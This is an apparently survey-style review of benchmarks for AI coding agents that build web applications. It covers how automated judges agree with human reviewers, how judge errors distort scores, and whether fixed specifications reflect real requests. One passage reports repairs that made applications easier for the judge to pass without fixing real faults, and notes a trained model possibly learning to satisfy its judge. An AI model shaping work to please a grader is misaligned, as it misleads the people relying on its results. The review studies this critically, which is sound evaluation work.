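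Language models wrote the specifications for WebGameBench, and GPT-5 drafted those for Vibe Code Bench. This might favour models from the same family, which may interpret phrasing similarly and fill gaps with the same assumptions. Wording does matter, since a paraphrase alone raised GPT-5.2's functional score on RAL-Bench by several points. But nobody has shown that a model does better on specifications written by a model from the same family. An OpenAI model came first on Vibe Code Bench in March 2026, but in December two Anthropic models and one from Google led OpenAI's best. This is evidence against a large advantage for OpenAI but can't rule out a small one. A direct test would have several model families write specifications for the same ideas and then have all of them build from each version.

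One of the models tested in WebGameBench also influenced its choice of tasks. You et al. ran a pilot in which Claude Opus 4.6 built games, questionnaires, tools and other browser software. It produced usable games 77.9 percent of the time and excellent ones 21.5 percent, which the researchers took as a sign that games were practical to build but still hard to do well. Opus 4.6 later came second in the benchmark. Any advantage it gained is probably small, because the pilot compared broad kinds of software and did not select individual games, but using several companies' models in the pilot would have avoided this concern.

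A judge can be wrong even if it grades every agent. If it always misreads dragging as clicking, grading the same work five times will produce the same wrong verdict. An agent that often builds drag controls will also lose more points than one that uses buttons. Replacing the judge can expose an error that regrading with the same judge would miss. Tran and colleagues found one model, GPT-5.2, whose verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on most substeps.

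### Has anyone tested the separation itself?

To measure the value of each separation, researchers would need to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without it. Nobody seems to have done this for a benchmark of whole applications.

Ma and colleagues came closest to testing the third separation by varying whether agents could run the acceptance tests, but they studied only two agents on one task. AgentSWE varied how much the builders learned about the judging by changing the number of examples, but only on two tasks.

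*DeepSWE v1.1* is the nearest comparison for delivery and judgment together. It keeps the original DeepSWE tasks but tests each agent's committed code (the version it saved to the project) in a clean, isolated environment, so nothing else the agent left on its working machine can affect the result. Overall pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version.

That suggests the cleaner separation had little effect on the scores, and its makers mainly present it as a way to make results easier to reproduce and audit. But the update also changed how the agents ran, fixed the outside libraries and removed tests that gave inconsistent results. Those changes could have pushed scores the other way and hidden an effect of the separation.

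Researchers could test part of the first separation using only stored games. One judge would examine each game with the frozen specification, and another would examine the same game with only its one-line description. If the second judge's verdicts varied more between repeated runs, the difference would show how much the shared specification reduces variation in verdicts.

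## How reliable automated judges of running software are

Even with a clear requirement and a fair delivery procedure, an evaluation is of little use if the judge misreads the application. Researchers estimate how often this happens by measuring the judge's agreement with people. In eight such studies from 2026, the judges that the researchers relied on agreed with people 82 to 99 percent of the time on the main measure. These percentages are hard to compare, and even a judge that is right 90 percent of the time can understate or hide real differences between coding agents.

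### People playing the same games

You et al. compared their automated judge with five human reviewers on 43 games, each of which received two independent human tests. The judge agreed with the reviewers on whether a game was usable 66.7 percent of the time at medium reasoning effort, 82.1 percent at high effort and 85.0 percent at the highest effort, which was used for the main results. When the judge also had to separate EXCELLENT from USABLE games, agreement at the highest effort was only 50.0 percent.

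A few of the 43 games seem to be missing from the comparison, since 34 out of 40 gives 85.0 percent but no whole number out of 43 does. If 40 remained, the 95 percent interval for the true agreement is about 71 to 93 percent. High and highest effort differ by only a game or two, so only the increase from medium effort is large enough to take seriously.

On the same assumption, the judge and the reviewers gave 20 games identical labels. They agreed that another 14 were at least usable but disagreed about whether they were excellent. For 12 of these, the reviewers chose EXCELLENT and the judge chose USABLE. Agents' excellent rates on WebGameBench would therefore probably be much higher if people gave the labels. You et al. say the excellent rate still benefits from human review.

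The reviewers can be wrong too. In a game that simulates several years of running a farm, the judge set up states such as the fifth year's accounts and a shortage of money. It found that the page didn't show how the crops were growing and that a technology event did not follow the specification. Someone playing for a few minutes might never reach that event. Two senior experts examined the disagreements, but they concentrated on which labels the judge and the reviewers had confused, so the published results don't show how often the judge found a fault that the reviewers missed.

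### People carrying out the same steps

Tran and colleagues tested four models as judges of the same software. They had three models build an application from each of six specifications, which produced 18 applications with 1,401 substeps in total. For each application, two of the three human reviewers performed every substep by hand in a browser, without seeing the code or the error console.

| Judge | Average agreement with the reviewers |
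|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |
| One human reviewer against another | 88.6% to 93.6% |

The first three judges came within a few points of the lowest agreement between two people. GPT-5.2 matched the reviewers less than half the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. Tran and colleagues don't explain why. If people passed 64 percent of the substeps, a judge that marked nearly every substep as failed would get about this result, so GPT-5.2 may have had trouble operating the browser tool. It tied for third place at building the applications, so it can't have been a generally weak model, and a model that builds software well can evidently still judge it poorly.

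### What a recording leaves out

Having people review a recording of the judge's work is quicker than having them test the software again. Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) mostly did this for *EvoWeb*, a benchmark in which agents extend a web application request by request. They drew 300 browser tests at random, 100 of each of three kinds. Annotators saw the request, the test, and the judge's screenshots and actions, but not its verdict. They opened the application themselves if this evidence left the outcome unclear.

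| People's label | Judge: fail | Judge: partial | Judge: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| Partial | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Pass | 4 | 4 | 204 |

The labels matched in 263 of the 300 tests, or 87.7 percent. Agreement was 95.0 percent on the 261 tests that annotators could settle from the screenshots, but only 38.5 percent on the 39 where they had to open the application. Because the annotators opened the application only in unclear cases, the lower figure doesn't mean that live inspection would overturn most verdicts. But those 39 tests accounted for 24 of the 37 disagreements, including all the navigation errors the annotators found.

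The 95.0 percent may also overstate the judge's reliability. A recording shows only what the judge did, so people watching it can't see a defect that the judge never triggered. This is a small problem in EvoWeb, where tests name the exact action and the expected result, but it would be a bigger one in WebGameBench, where the judge chooses what to try.

A modest error in an automated judge's scores can change a finding. In the audited sample, people's scores averaged 0.775 for tests of a newly requested feature and 0.720 for tests of whether that feature worked with an earlier one. The judge's scores averaged 0.770 for both, so its slight overscoring of the second kind was enough to erase the difference.

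### The other audits

In *TeleGen*, which presents a method for repairing web applications using runtime logs, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the browsing judge they had used on WebGen-Bench. They sampled 30 tests that the judge had passed and 30 that it had failed. One annotator, who could not see the verdicts, reviewed the recordings and agreed with 28 of the passes and 26 of the failures. According to Nukrai and colleagues, *WebGen-Bench* had earlier reported 86 to 94 percent agreement for the same procedure.

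*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of web interfaces with written interaction tests, compared its automated judge's ratings with people's on 100 samples for each of three models. The judge and the people each rated completion as full, partial or none. Agreement was 86 percent for Claude Sonnet 4's interfaces, 82 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 85 percent for those of a small model that Tsai and colleagues had trained.

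The table sets these studies beside the remaining three.

| Study | What received a verdict | What the people did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | 43 games | Played each game | 85.0% on usable or not, 50.0% on three labels |
| Tran and colleagues | 1,401 substeps in 18 applications | Carried out every substep | 36.1% to 86.4%, depending on the judge |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,082 test steps | Experts gave their own verdicts on the steps | 99% |
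| Nukrai and colleagues | 300 browser tests | Studied recordings, opened the application for 39 | 87.7% on three labels |
| Luo and colleagues | 60 browser tests, half of them passes | One person studied recordings | 90.0% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 100 samples for each of three models | Gave one of three labels | 82% to 86% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 726 criteria from 30 problems | Two people labelled separately, a third settled disputes | 83.5% |
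| Xu and colleagues | 20 samples | Four experts reviewed the judge's assessments | Over 95% |

The last row is the weakest evidence. If each of the 20 samples was a single judgment, all 20 must have been correct, because 19 out of 20 is exactly 95 percent. Even a perfect result on 20 judgments is compatible with a true rate as low as 83 percent. The experts also reviewed assessments the judge had already made, and accepting a plausible verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently.

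### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

The judges in ViBench and WebGameBench could be equally good, although ViBench's figure of 99 percent is the highest and WebGameBench's 85 percent is among the lowest. ViBench measures its judge on single steps, while WebGameBench measures its judge on whole games. If a judge is right on each step 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every step right in 82 percent of 20-step applications and 74 percent of 30-step ones. Real errors come in clusters, which makes the drop smaller, but it could still explain the gap between the two figures.

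The number of possible labels also affects a judge's reliability. WebGameBench's judge falls from 85 to 50 percent when a third label is added. EvoWeb and WebUIProof both use three labels.

The share of software that works also affects how impressive an agreement rate is. In EvoWeb's sample, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with people 71 percent of the time. In the WebGen-Bench audit, which deliberately included as many failures as passes, that judge would have agreed 53 percent of the time, so 90 percent agreement is more impressive there. Luo and colleagues also calculated what their agreement would be with the natural mix of passes and failures, and got 91.7 percent.

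JoyFrontBench's 83.5 percent agreement and kappa of 0.651 together imply that the more common verdict made up only about 60 percent of the sample. Yet the five models that Qiao and colleagues tested averaged a task score of 87 percent on the same 30 problems. The audited criteria therefore seem to include more failures than these models usually produce, which makes them harder to judge than the criteria in ordinary scoring.

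ViBench's 99 percent agreement over 1,082 steps means about 11 disagreements, and their importance could depend heavily on the mix of working and broken steps. If half the steps were broken, 11 mistakes would be trivial. If only 5 percent were broken, or about 54 steps, the judge could have misjudged up to a fifth of them.

### How judges go wrong

Some working features fail tests because the judge cannot operate them. In an application for logging calls to clients, described by Luo and colleagues, the judge had to choose a client from an ordinary dropdown menu. The list of clients loaded correctly, and a person could probably have used the menu, but the judge never selected a client and the test failed. The test passed after the researchers' repair agent replaced the menu with large clickable cards.

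Nukrai and colleagues found enough problems of this kind to redesign their tests. Engineers inspected about 200 test runs while building EvoWeb. They then ruled out any test that requires hovering, dragging, keyboard navigation or moving a slider, and had users type numbers into text boxes instead. This makes the judge more reliable, but EvoWeb can no longer test whether an agent can build a working slider.

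A judge can also run out of steps before it reaches the feature. Tsai and colleagues varied the number of steps that their judge could take on each task and sorted its errors by cause:

| | Limit of 5 steps | Limit of 10 steps | Limit of 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 80.0% | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| Ran out of steps | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Interface did not respond as expected | 10.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
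| Could not find the control | 3.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 100 samples, so they are best treated as approximate. Allowing more steps eliminated the timeouts and reduced total errors by a third, but failures to find a control nearly tripled, probably because some runs that used to time out now continue until the judge can't find a control it needs. Raising the limit further would do little to reduce the remaining errors, because none of them came from a lack of steps.

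Automated judges also pass broken software. In EvoWeb, the judge fully passed 7 of the 62 tests that people had marked as failed and gave another 7 partial credit. In the WebGen-Bench audit, 2 of the 30 passes were wrong. A benchmark's makers are less likely to notice wrong passes than wrong failures in everyday use, because developers have no reason to complain when their application passes unfairly.

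Deciding which of two applications is better is a different problem for judges, and Li and colleagues built WebDevJudge in 2025 to test it. According to Qiao and colleagues, it compares automated judges with people's preferences between pairs of web pages, both when the judge sees static material and when it can interact. Qiao and colleagues cite it as evidence that models and people disagree. Because preferences are partly a matter of taste, that disagreement is weaker evidence about whether a judge can tell if a button works.

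### What the errors do to a score

Raw agreement is not enough to work out the effect on a score, because wrongly failing good software lowers the score and wrongly passing bad software raises it. Let $p$ be the true share of items that work, $a$ the share of working items that the judge accepts, and $r$ the share of broken items that it rejects. The score it reports is

$$q = a\,p + (1 - r)(1 - p)$$

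Take a judge that accepts 95 percent of working items and rejects 80 percent of broken ones. Then $q = 0.20 + 0.75p$:

| True share that works | Share that the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

Two agents with true pass rates of 60 and 80 percent get scores of 65 and 80, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 15. This judge scores agents below 80 percent too high and those above it too low. The 80 percent agent's total is correct only because the judge's false passes and false failures cancel out.

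These rates are realistic. EvoWeb's judge fully accepted 204 of 212 working items (96 percent) and fully rejected 48 of 62 broken ones (77 percent). The WebGen-Bench audit checked 30 tests that the judge had passed and 30 that it had failed, so its results need to be weighted by the total number of tests in each group, 493 passed and 154 failed. This gives an acceptance rate of 96 percent and a rejection rate of 80 percent, but both estimates are rough because the samples are small.

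A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. If the measured gap is three quarters of its true size, a benchmark needs about $(20/15)^2 \approx 1.8$ times as many tasks to detect it with the same confidence.

The effect is much worse when an application passes only if every step does. Suppose that each application has 20 steps, and that the judge's errors are independent and equally likely on every step. A perfect application then passes with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36 percent, and one with a single broken step passes with probability $0.20 \times 0.95^{19}$, or 7.5 percent. If 60 percent of one agent's applications are perfect, 80 percent of another's are, and the rest have one broken step each, the reported success rates are 25 and 30 percent, so the gap between the agents shrinks from 20 points to less than 6.

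Clustered errors would reduce this effect, but a strict rule still requires a judge that very rarely marks a working step as failed. If the judge accepted 99 percent of working steps, 82 percent of perfect applications would pass. Vibe Code Bench checks reported failures a second time to catch this type of error.

### When the ranking survives

In the formula above, a higher true rate always gives a higher score if $a + r$ is greater than 1, meaning that the judge accepts working items more often than broken ones. The scores then rank agents correctly, apart from chance, even if every score is wrong. A judge that fails everything has $a = 0$ and $r = 1$, so every agent gets zero.

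This works only if the judge has the same error rates for every agent. Suppose that agent A's applications truly work 80 percent of the time and agent B's 75 percent. A tends to use sliders and drag-and-drop, which the judge handles badly, so the judge accepts only 85 percent of A's working items. A then scores 72 percent and B scores 76, which ranks the better agent lower. Running more tasks would only make this wrong result look more certain.

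Nukrai and colleagues checked how much the choice of judge mattered by having four models judge the same runs by eight coding agents. The table shows overall scores, between 0 and 1, for six of the agents.

| Judge | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 (original) | 0.694 | 0.684 | 0.622 | 0.608 | 0.607 | 0.377 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.703 | 0.638 | 0.578 | 0.582 | 0.616 | 0.364 |
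| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.620 | 0.575 | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.582 | 0.529 | 0.461 | 0.501 | 0.489 | 0.320 |

Replacing Sonnet 4.6 as judge reversed the order of only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents. All the reversals were among GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which the original judge had scored within 0.015 of each other.

The scores themselves changed with the judge. Under the Qwen judge, Fable 5's score fell by 0.112 and Haiku 4.5's by 0.057. Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 was 0.010 under the original judge, which looks like a tie, but between 0.038 and 0.065 under the other three, which looks like a real lead. Scores from different judges shouldn't appear on the same leaderboard, even when each judge agrees well with people.

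Nukrai and colleagues found no sign that judges favour applications built by their own model. Sonnet 4.6 placed itself fifth, while two of the other judges placed it third.

Rankings are at more risk when a developer uses the judge's own verdicts to improve an agent. Luo and colleagues found 106 tests that passed after a repair with runtime logs but not after a repair without them, and they examined 30 of these. In 24 the repair fixed a real fault, in 2 it did so and also made the result easier to judge, and in 4 it only made the application easier for the judge to operate or read. If the same proportion holds for all 106, about 14 of the gains were not improvements for an ordinary user. Another 51 tests passed only without the logs, so the net gain was 55 tests, or 8.5 percentage points. Subtracting the 14 leaves a gain of about 6 points.

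WebUIProof hints at something similar. Tsai and colleagues trained their small model partly on the results of interaction tests run by a browsing agent. On five of that model's 100 samples, the judge and the people gave opposite verdicts, one finding full completion and the other none. This happened once for Claude Sonnet 4 and three times for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These numbers are too small to show that the small model had learned to satisfy the judge, but anyone who trains an agent this way should check for it.

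### How much a second judge helps

An obvious remedy is to ask another model. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes, and the figures from Tran and colleagues allow an estimate. On a pass-or-fail question, two judges who are both wrong must give the same answer. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates and $b$ is the share of items on which both are wrong, they agree with each other on

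$$1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2b$$

of the items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from the reviewers on 13.6 percent of substeps and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15.3 percent, and the two models agreed with each other on 86.5 percent. Solving for $b$ gives 7.7 percent, whereas independent errors would overlap on only about 2 percent. So on more than half of the substeps where Sonnet differed from the reviewers, Gemini gave the same verdict as Sonnet. Sonnet 4.6 overlaps with Sonnet 4.5 by almost the same amount, so choosing a judge from another company made little difference.

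This estimate is rough because each agreement figure comes from a slightly different set of substeps. Some of the shared "errors" may also be ambiguous steps or reviewers' mistakes. Others probably occur because all the judges used the same browser tool. If the tool can't operate a dropdown, changing the model won't help, so adding a judge that controls the browser differently might help more than adding a second model.

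The rule for combining two verdicts also matters. Suppose two judges each accept 95 percent of working items and reject 80 percent of broken ones, with independent errors. If an item passes only when both accept it, they accept 90 percent of working items and reject 96 percent of broken ones, and a 20-point gap shrinks only to about 17. If one acceptance is enough, they accept nearly all working items but reject only 64 percent of broken ones, and the gap shrinks to about 13. Rechecking only the failures, as Vibe Code Bench does, resembles the second rule. It can reverse wrongful failures but can't catch a defect the first judge missed. It can still be the right choice under an all-steps rule, where one wrongly failed step fails the whole test.

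### What evidence and human checks add

JoyFrontBench's automatic check confirms that each verdict has suitable evidence, but the judge interprets that evidence. Even with this check, Qiao and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with people on about one criterion in six and scored problems 3.6 points too high on average.

Evidence such as screenshots is more useful for finding the judge's mistakes afterwards. If a screenshot shows a transfer of a negative amount reaching the confirmation page, a person can see at once that the judge was right to record a failure. Missing features are harder to confirm, because a screenshot without a search box doesn't prove that the application has none. The box may be behind a menu that the judge never opened.

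The most direct remedy is to have people check a sample and then correct the score. Rearranging the earlier formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{q - (1 - r)}{a + r - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. With $a = 0.95$ and $r = 0.80$, a reported rate of 65 percent becomes 60 percent. The corrected rate is sensitive to $r$. It is 54 percent if the judge rejects 70 percent of broken items, and 65 percent if it rejects 90 percent.

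Estimating $r$ that precisely takes many broken items. EvoWeb's 62 are enough to estimate it to within about 10 points either way, which is the range in that example, and halving the uncertainty would take about 250. As agents improve, a random sample contains fewer failures, so benchmark makers should deliberately include more of the items that the judge marked as failures and then weight the results, as Luo and colleagues did. They should also sample every agent's work, because a judge can be biased against one agent without the average error rate showing it. None of the eight studies has a large enough sample for each agent to rule that out.

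Planting faults, as the game-engine study did, makes some of a judge's errors easier to measure. Nobody has to label the broken games, because the people who planted the faults already know what is wrong. But this tests only whether the judge notices defects those people thought of. It doesn't show how often the judge fails good software, which people still have to find out by using the applications themselves.

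## Whether one fixed requirement represents real software work

Even an error-free judge would measure only how well an agent builds from the requirement it receives. In WebGameBench, that requirement is complete before the agent starts, and nobody adds to it later. The objection is that people rarely ask for software this way. They describe a rough idea, try the result, ask for more, change their minds, and leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. An agent might therefore score high on a kind of task that few customers would give it.

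### What people ask coding agents for

The most direct evidence comes from *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026). The three work for JetBrains and analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent inside the company's programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and about one in ten had eight or more. Opening messages averaged 31 words, while WebGameBench's specifications average 36 separate statements, which makes them far more detailed than what these engineers usually typed.

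Bug fixes and new features made up about 45 percent of the engineers' messages, compared with 94 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In their other messages, the engineers asked the agent to explain code, plan a change, review work or run a command, often switching between these within a session. A language model sorted the messages, and three models agreed on only 76 percent of the labels, so the shares are approximate.

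The same data partly support the fixed requirement, because 51 percent of the sessions had a single user message. But a single message of a few dozen words isn't a complete specification, and some of those engineers may have given up or finished the job by hand. They were also mostly working on existing projects, so their habits may be a poor guide to those of someone who wants a new game. Slinko and colleagues found different patterns in three public collections of sessions. They conclude that no benchmark is realistic for everyone and that each should name the users it is meant to represent. By that standard, a complete specification is a fair model of a contractor building to an agreed brief.

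In *SWE-chat* (2026), one of those public collections, users who are unhappy with the result correct the agent, reject its work or report that something is broken. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. A benchmark with one request and one delivery would record the initial failure but not the agent's inability to use the corrections.

Slinko and colleagues tested whether asking in stages changes the results by having a language model split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into up to three successive requests. The overall requirements and final tests stayed the same. Splitting roughly doubled the cost for the four models they tested, but success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than the normal variation between runs. On these tasks, the single request therefore gave a reasonable estimate of success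 but a poor estimate of cost. However, the researchers fixed every message in advance, so the simulated user never reacted to the agent's work.

### Adding features to an application the agent built

EvoWeb tests how agents handle a series of requests for the same website. Nukrai and colleagues took 32 website specifications from WebGen-Bench and wrote nine follow-up requests for each, adapting features from real websites. For a page that collects someone's links, for example, the user asks for a button that pins a link to the top of its group, and for buttons that move links up and down. The agent keeps its code and the conversation from one request to the next but never sees test results.

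After each follow-up request, the judge runs five tests in a browser:

- Three functional tests check the new feature. One of them checks that an unpinned link returns to its old position instead of dropping to the bottom.
- An integration test checks that the new feature works with an earlier one. Moving a link in the editor should also move it in the preview, which the user asked for several requests before.
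- A backward test repeats a test from an earlier request, such as whether a scheduled link is visible.

The main score, called the Grade, allows for users who give up after a bad result. Let $a_r$ be the average test score on request $r$, from 0 to 1, and $m_{r-1}$ the lowest such average on any earlier request, with $m_0 = 1$. Over $R$ requests,

$$\text{Grade} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r\, m_{r-1}$$

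An early failure therefore reduces the credit for everything after it. An agent that scores 0.5 on the first of ten requests and 1 on the other nine gets a Grade of 0.50. If the 0.5 comes on the last request instead, the Grade is 0.95.

Claude Fable 5's Grade of 0.694, the highest of 14 models, depends heavily on how patient the user is assumed to be. Its average score is 0.897 if the user always continues after an imperfect result, but 0.208 if the user leaves after the first one. Nukrai and colleagues weight all levels of patience between these extremes equally, by convention rather than from measurements of real users.

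Connecting features was harder than adding them. Averaged over eight models, the Grade was 0.58 on backward tests, 0.55 on functional tests and 0.51 on integration tests, and the three test types ranked in the same order for every model. The true gap is probably a little larger, because the judge was slightly too lenient on integration tests in the human audit. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the eight, often gave each page its own copy of the data, so a record added on one page never appeared on another.

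Agents rarely broke finished features. When the judge repeated tests that an application had passed, the application failed or only partly passed 5.2 percent of them. When the judge repeated tests that an application had failed, 29 percent had better results, because later work had fixed the fault or because the judge was inconsistent.

An agent's own earlier mistakes can also make later work harder. In ViBench, Zhong and colleagues had models add features both to applications they had built themselves and to a clean reference version. Seven of the nine models did worse on their own code, and complete failures were much more common there. The count alone is weak evidence, because a split of seven to two or wider would occur 18 percent of the time if each model were equally likely to do better on either version. The rise in complete failures makes the evidence more convincing.

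The models did better when extending the clean version than when building from scratch, although Vaezipoor describes adding a feature as inherently harder because the agent must first understand the existing code. The difficulty seems to come more from flaws in the existing code than from having to work with existing code at all, so a benchmark that always supplies a clean starting point probably overstates how well an agent can continue its own project.

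### Requests in stages, with corrections

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares giving an agent a complete specification with giving it requirements over a conversation. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in 34 existing projects. In one task, the user of the drawing program Excalidraw first asks for a "Grow" menu, then for the menu to create a new shape joined to the old one, then for the connecting line to reroute itself when either shape moves. Three more stages add shape conversion, blur effects and clipping.

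The benchmark distinguishes a new request from a correction. Asking for lines that reroute when the user drags a shape adds a requirement. If a line then stays in place, reporting it is a correction, because the agent already had that requirement.

Twelve models attempted every task in three ways, with the same starting code, final requirements and tests:

| How the user asks | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
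|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% | 27.9% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| In stages, with up to two corrections per stage | 64.1% | 72.1% | 63.9% |

All twelve models did better when given the requirements in stages than all at the start, and better still with corrections. This counts against the view that a complete specification makes the job unrealistically easy. The reason may be that a long list of requirements is hard to satisfy in one go, or that each new message gives the agent another working session, while an agent given the full specification gets only one. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Slinko and colleagues may have found no such gain because they divided single issues, while FeatureLoop's tasks have up to eight stages.

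Models that scored higher when given everything at the start also tended to score higher with corrections (rank correlation of about 0.71). With corrections, Grok 4.6 rose from eleventh place to eighth, and its score more than doubled to 63.9 percent. With 61 tasks, each model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance explains some of the reordering.

The corrections worked less well than the final scores suggest. When a stage failed its checks, the agent got everything right within two corrections only 15.4 percent of the time. The task could still succeed because the user moved on to the next stage, where the agent could fix the fault. Even when an agent repaired the requirement it was working on, another was still unmet in 20.9 percent of cases. Of the requirements that had passed, 11.4 percent failed a later check.

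Feng and colleagues also examined the failed runs. In 75.3 percent of them, the agent had either skipped a relevant test of what the user would do or tested a substitute, such as an internal function. One agent's function for merging data passed its own test, but the live service kept using the old behaviour.

### A hundred changes in a row

Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StaminaBench*, went much further, planning 100 rounds of changes to one program. The agent builds a server that stores and returns data, then receives requests that each combine five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new kind of record. A separate program works out what the server should now do and tests the server over the network without looking at its code. The run ends when the server fails.

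Without test results as feedback, none of the seven openly published models passed many rounds. The best combination, GLM-5 in the agent program Mini-SWE, passed an average of 6.2, including the initial build. In another agent program, OpenCode, GLM-5 passed 4.5 rounds without feedback, 10.7 when told only that something had failed, and 57.0 when given detailed error messages and allowed two retries per round.

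Ending the run at the first failure makes the agents look worse than they might to a user. If an agent passes each round independently with probability $p$, it passes an average of about $p/(1-p)$ rounds before failing. An average of 6.2 rounds therefore corresponds to an 86 percent chance of passing each round. To have an even chance of completing the initial build and all 100 changes, an agent would need a 99.3 percent chance of passing each round.

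Many of the failures were also small, such as accepting an empty value where the instructions prohibited one. A real user might not notice this for weeks, and could not supply the precise error messages that helped GLM-5 so much. The study covers one kind of software and none of the leading closed models. Sobal and colleagues estimate that testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one agent program would have cost about $13,600.

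### Changing requests and fixed checks

People who favour a frozen requirement can reply that these benchmarks also freeze what the user wants, but as a series of requirements instead of a single one. After each stage, the judge compares the software with everything the user wants at that point. EvoWeb fixes all ten requests and their tests before any agent starts. In FeatureLoop, the agent's progress determines which messages the user sends, but it can't change the final requirements or the tests.

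This reply works well for requests that arrive in stages. WebGameBench could do the same by freezing a second specification that adds a two-player mode to Breakout, then judging the game against both. The reply works less well for people who change their minds, because most of these benchmarks only add requirements. In FeatureLoop, every requirement stays in force to the end, and EvoWeb's backward tests assume that earlier requests still apply. StaminaBench deletes and renames things, but its changes come from a fixed list of types rather than from a user who has tried the software and disliked it.

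Simulated users come closer to real software work. *UserSWE* (2026) bases its simulated user's behaviour on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant and reruns the tests after every turn. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the simulated user inspects the agent's files before replying and sends about seven messages per task. Two agents may therefore have quite different conversations, which is realistic but adds variation to their scores.

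In *SWE-Together* (2026), people couldn't reliably tell the simulated sessions from real ones. But the simulator processes only text, so it can't detect a misplaced button in the interface, and it works best when the user's goals are clear. Simulated users are therefore weakest in the main case behind the objection, where people don't know what they want until they see it.

What counts as finished can also depend on who is asking. One of the simulated users in PersonaCodeBench is a shop owner who can't install software, so a program that must be installed is no use to them, even if it works. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met both the original requirements and the user's added ones on 48 percent of tasks. The score is low partly because Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that a reference agent could solve in their original form but not with the user's requirements added.

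### When several applications would satisfy the request

Ambiguity is harder to handle than change. Suppose a user asks for a pause button in Breakout. When the player resumes, the ball could move at once or after a three-second countdown, and most users would accept either. A test that passes only if the ball moves at once would be too narrow, like the Pylint tests that required `get_annotation`.

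*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, gives a clear way to describe the problem. Let $\mathcal{B}(P)$ be the behaviour that the request requires, $\mathcal{B}(T)$ the behaviour that the tests demand, and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ the behaviour of the benchmark's own reference solution. In a sound task,

$$\mathcal{B}(T) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G)$$

The reference solution does everything the request requires, but it also includes choices the request left open, such as the countdown. Tests are too narrow if they require one of those choices, since $\mathcal{B}(T)$ then contains something outside $\mathcal{B}(P)$, and too lenient if they leave part of $\mathcal{B}(P)$ unchecked.

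Faulty tasks are hard to identify even when people look for them. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automated check flagged 200 tasks as broken, while human reviewers flagged 249. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired some tasks and discarded others, leaving 642 of the original 731.

FeatureLoop tried to prevent the problem by not letting the test writer and the author of the reference solution see each other's work. For some tasks, it also confirmed that the tests accepted valid alternative solutions and rejected deliberately faulty ones. EvoWeb's rules require every expected result to hold for any reasonable version of the application. For 284 of its 288 follow-up requests, at least one application passed all five tests. This shows that the tests for those requests are compatible with each other, but not that they would accept every reasonable application.

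These precautions make the scores fairer by removing ambiguity from the request. EvoWeb's simulated user writes casually but includes every exact value the tests need, and WebGameBench's specifications settle any ambiguity in advance. Neither benchmark can therefore test whether an agent makes sensible choices when a request omits details, or asks about them when it should.

A judge used instead of fixed tests must still decide whether a choice the requirement doesn't specify is acceptable. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) suggests that models often get this wrong. Four coding agents wrote automatic checks from written specifications for 291 tasks. Their checks rejected software that satisfied the specification on 15 to 27 percent of tasks, and missed a violation on 18 to 35 percent. A judge that uses the application may have lower error rates because it can look again before deciding, but WebGameBench's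 judge also has to derive checks from a specification.

A benchmark's makers could build several good but deliberately different versions of the same application and count how many the judge rejects. In Breakout, for example, one version might resume immediately after a pause and another might count down first. If people disagree about whether a version is acceptable, the requirement is unclear on that point, and the makers should rewrite it or leave that behaviour out of the score.
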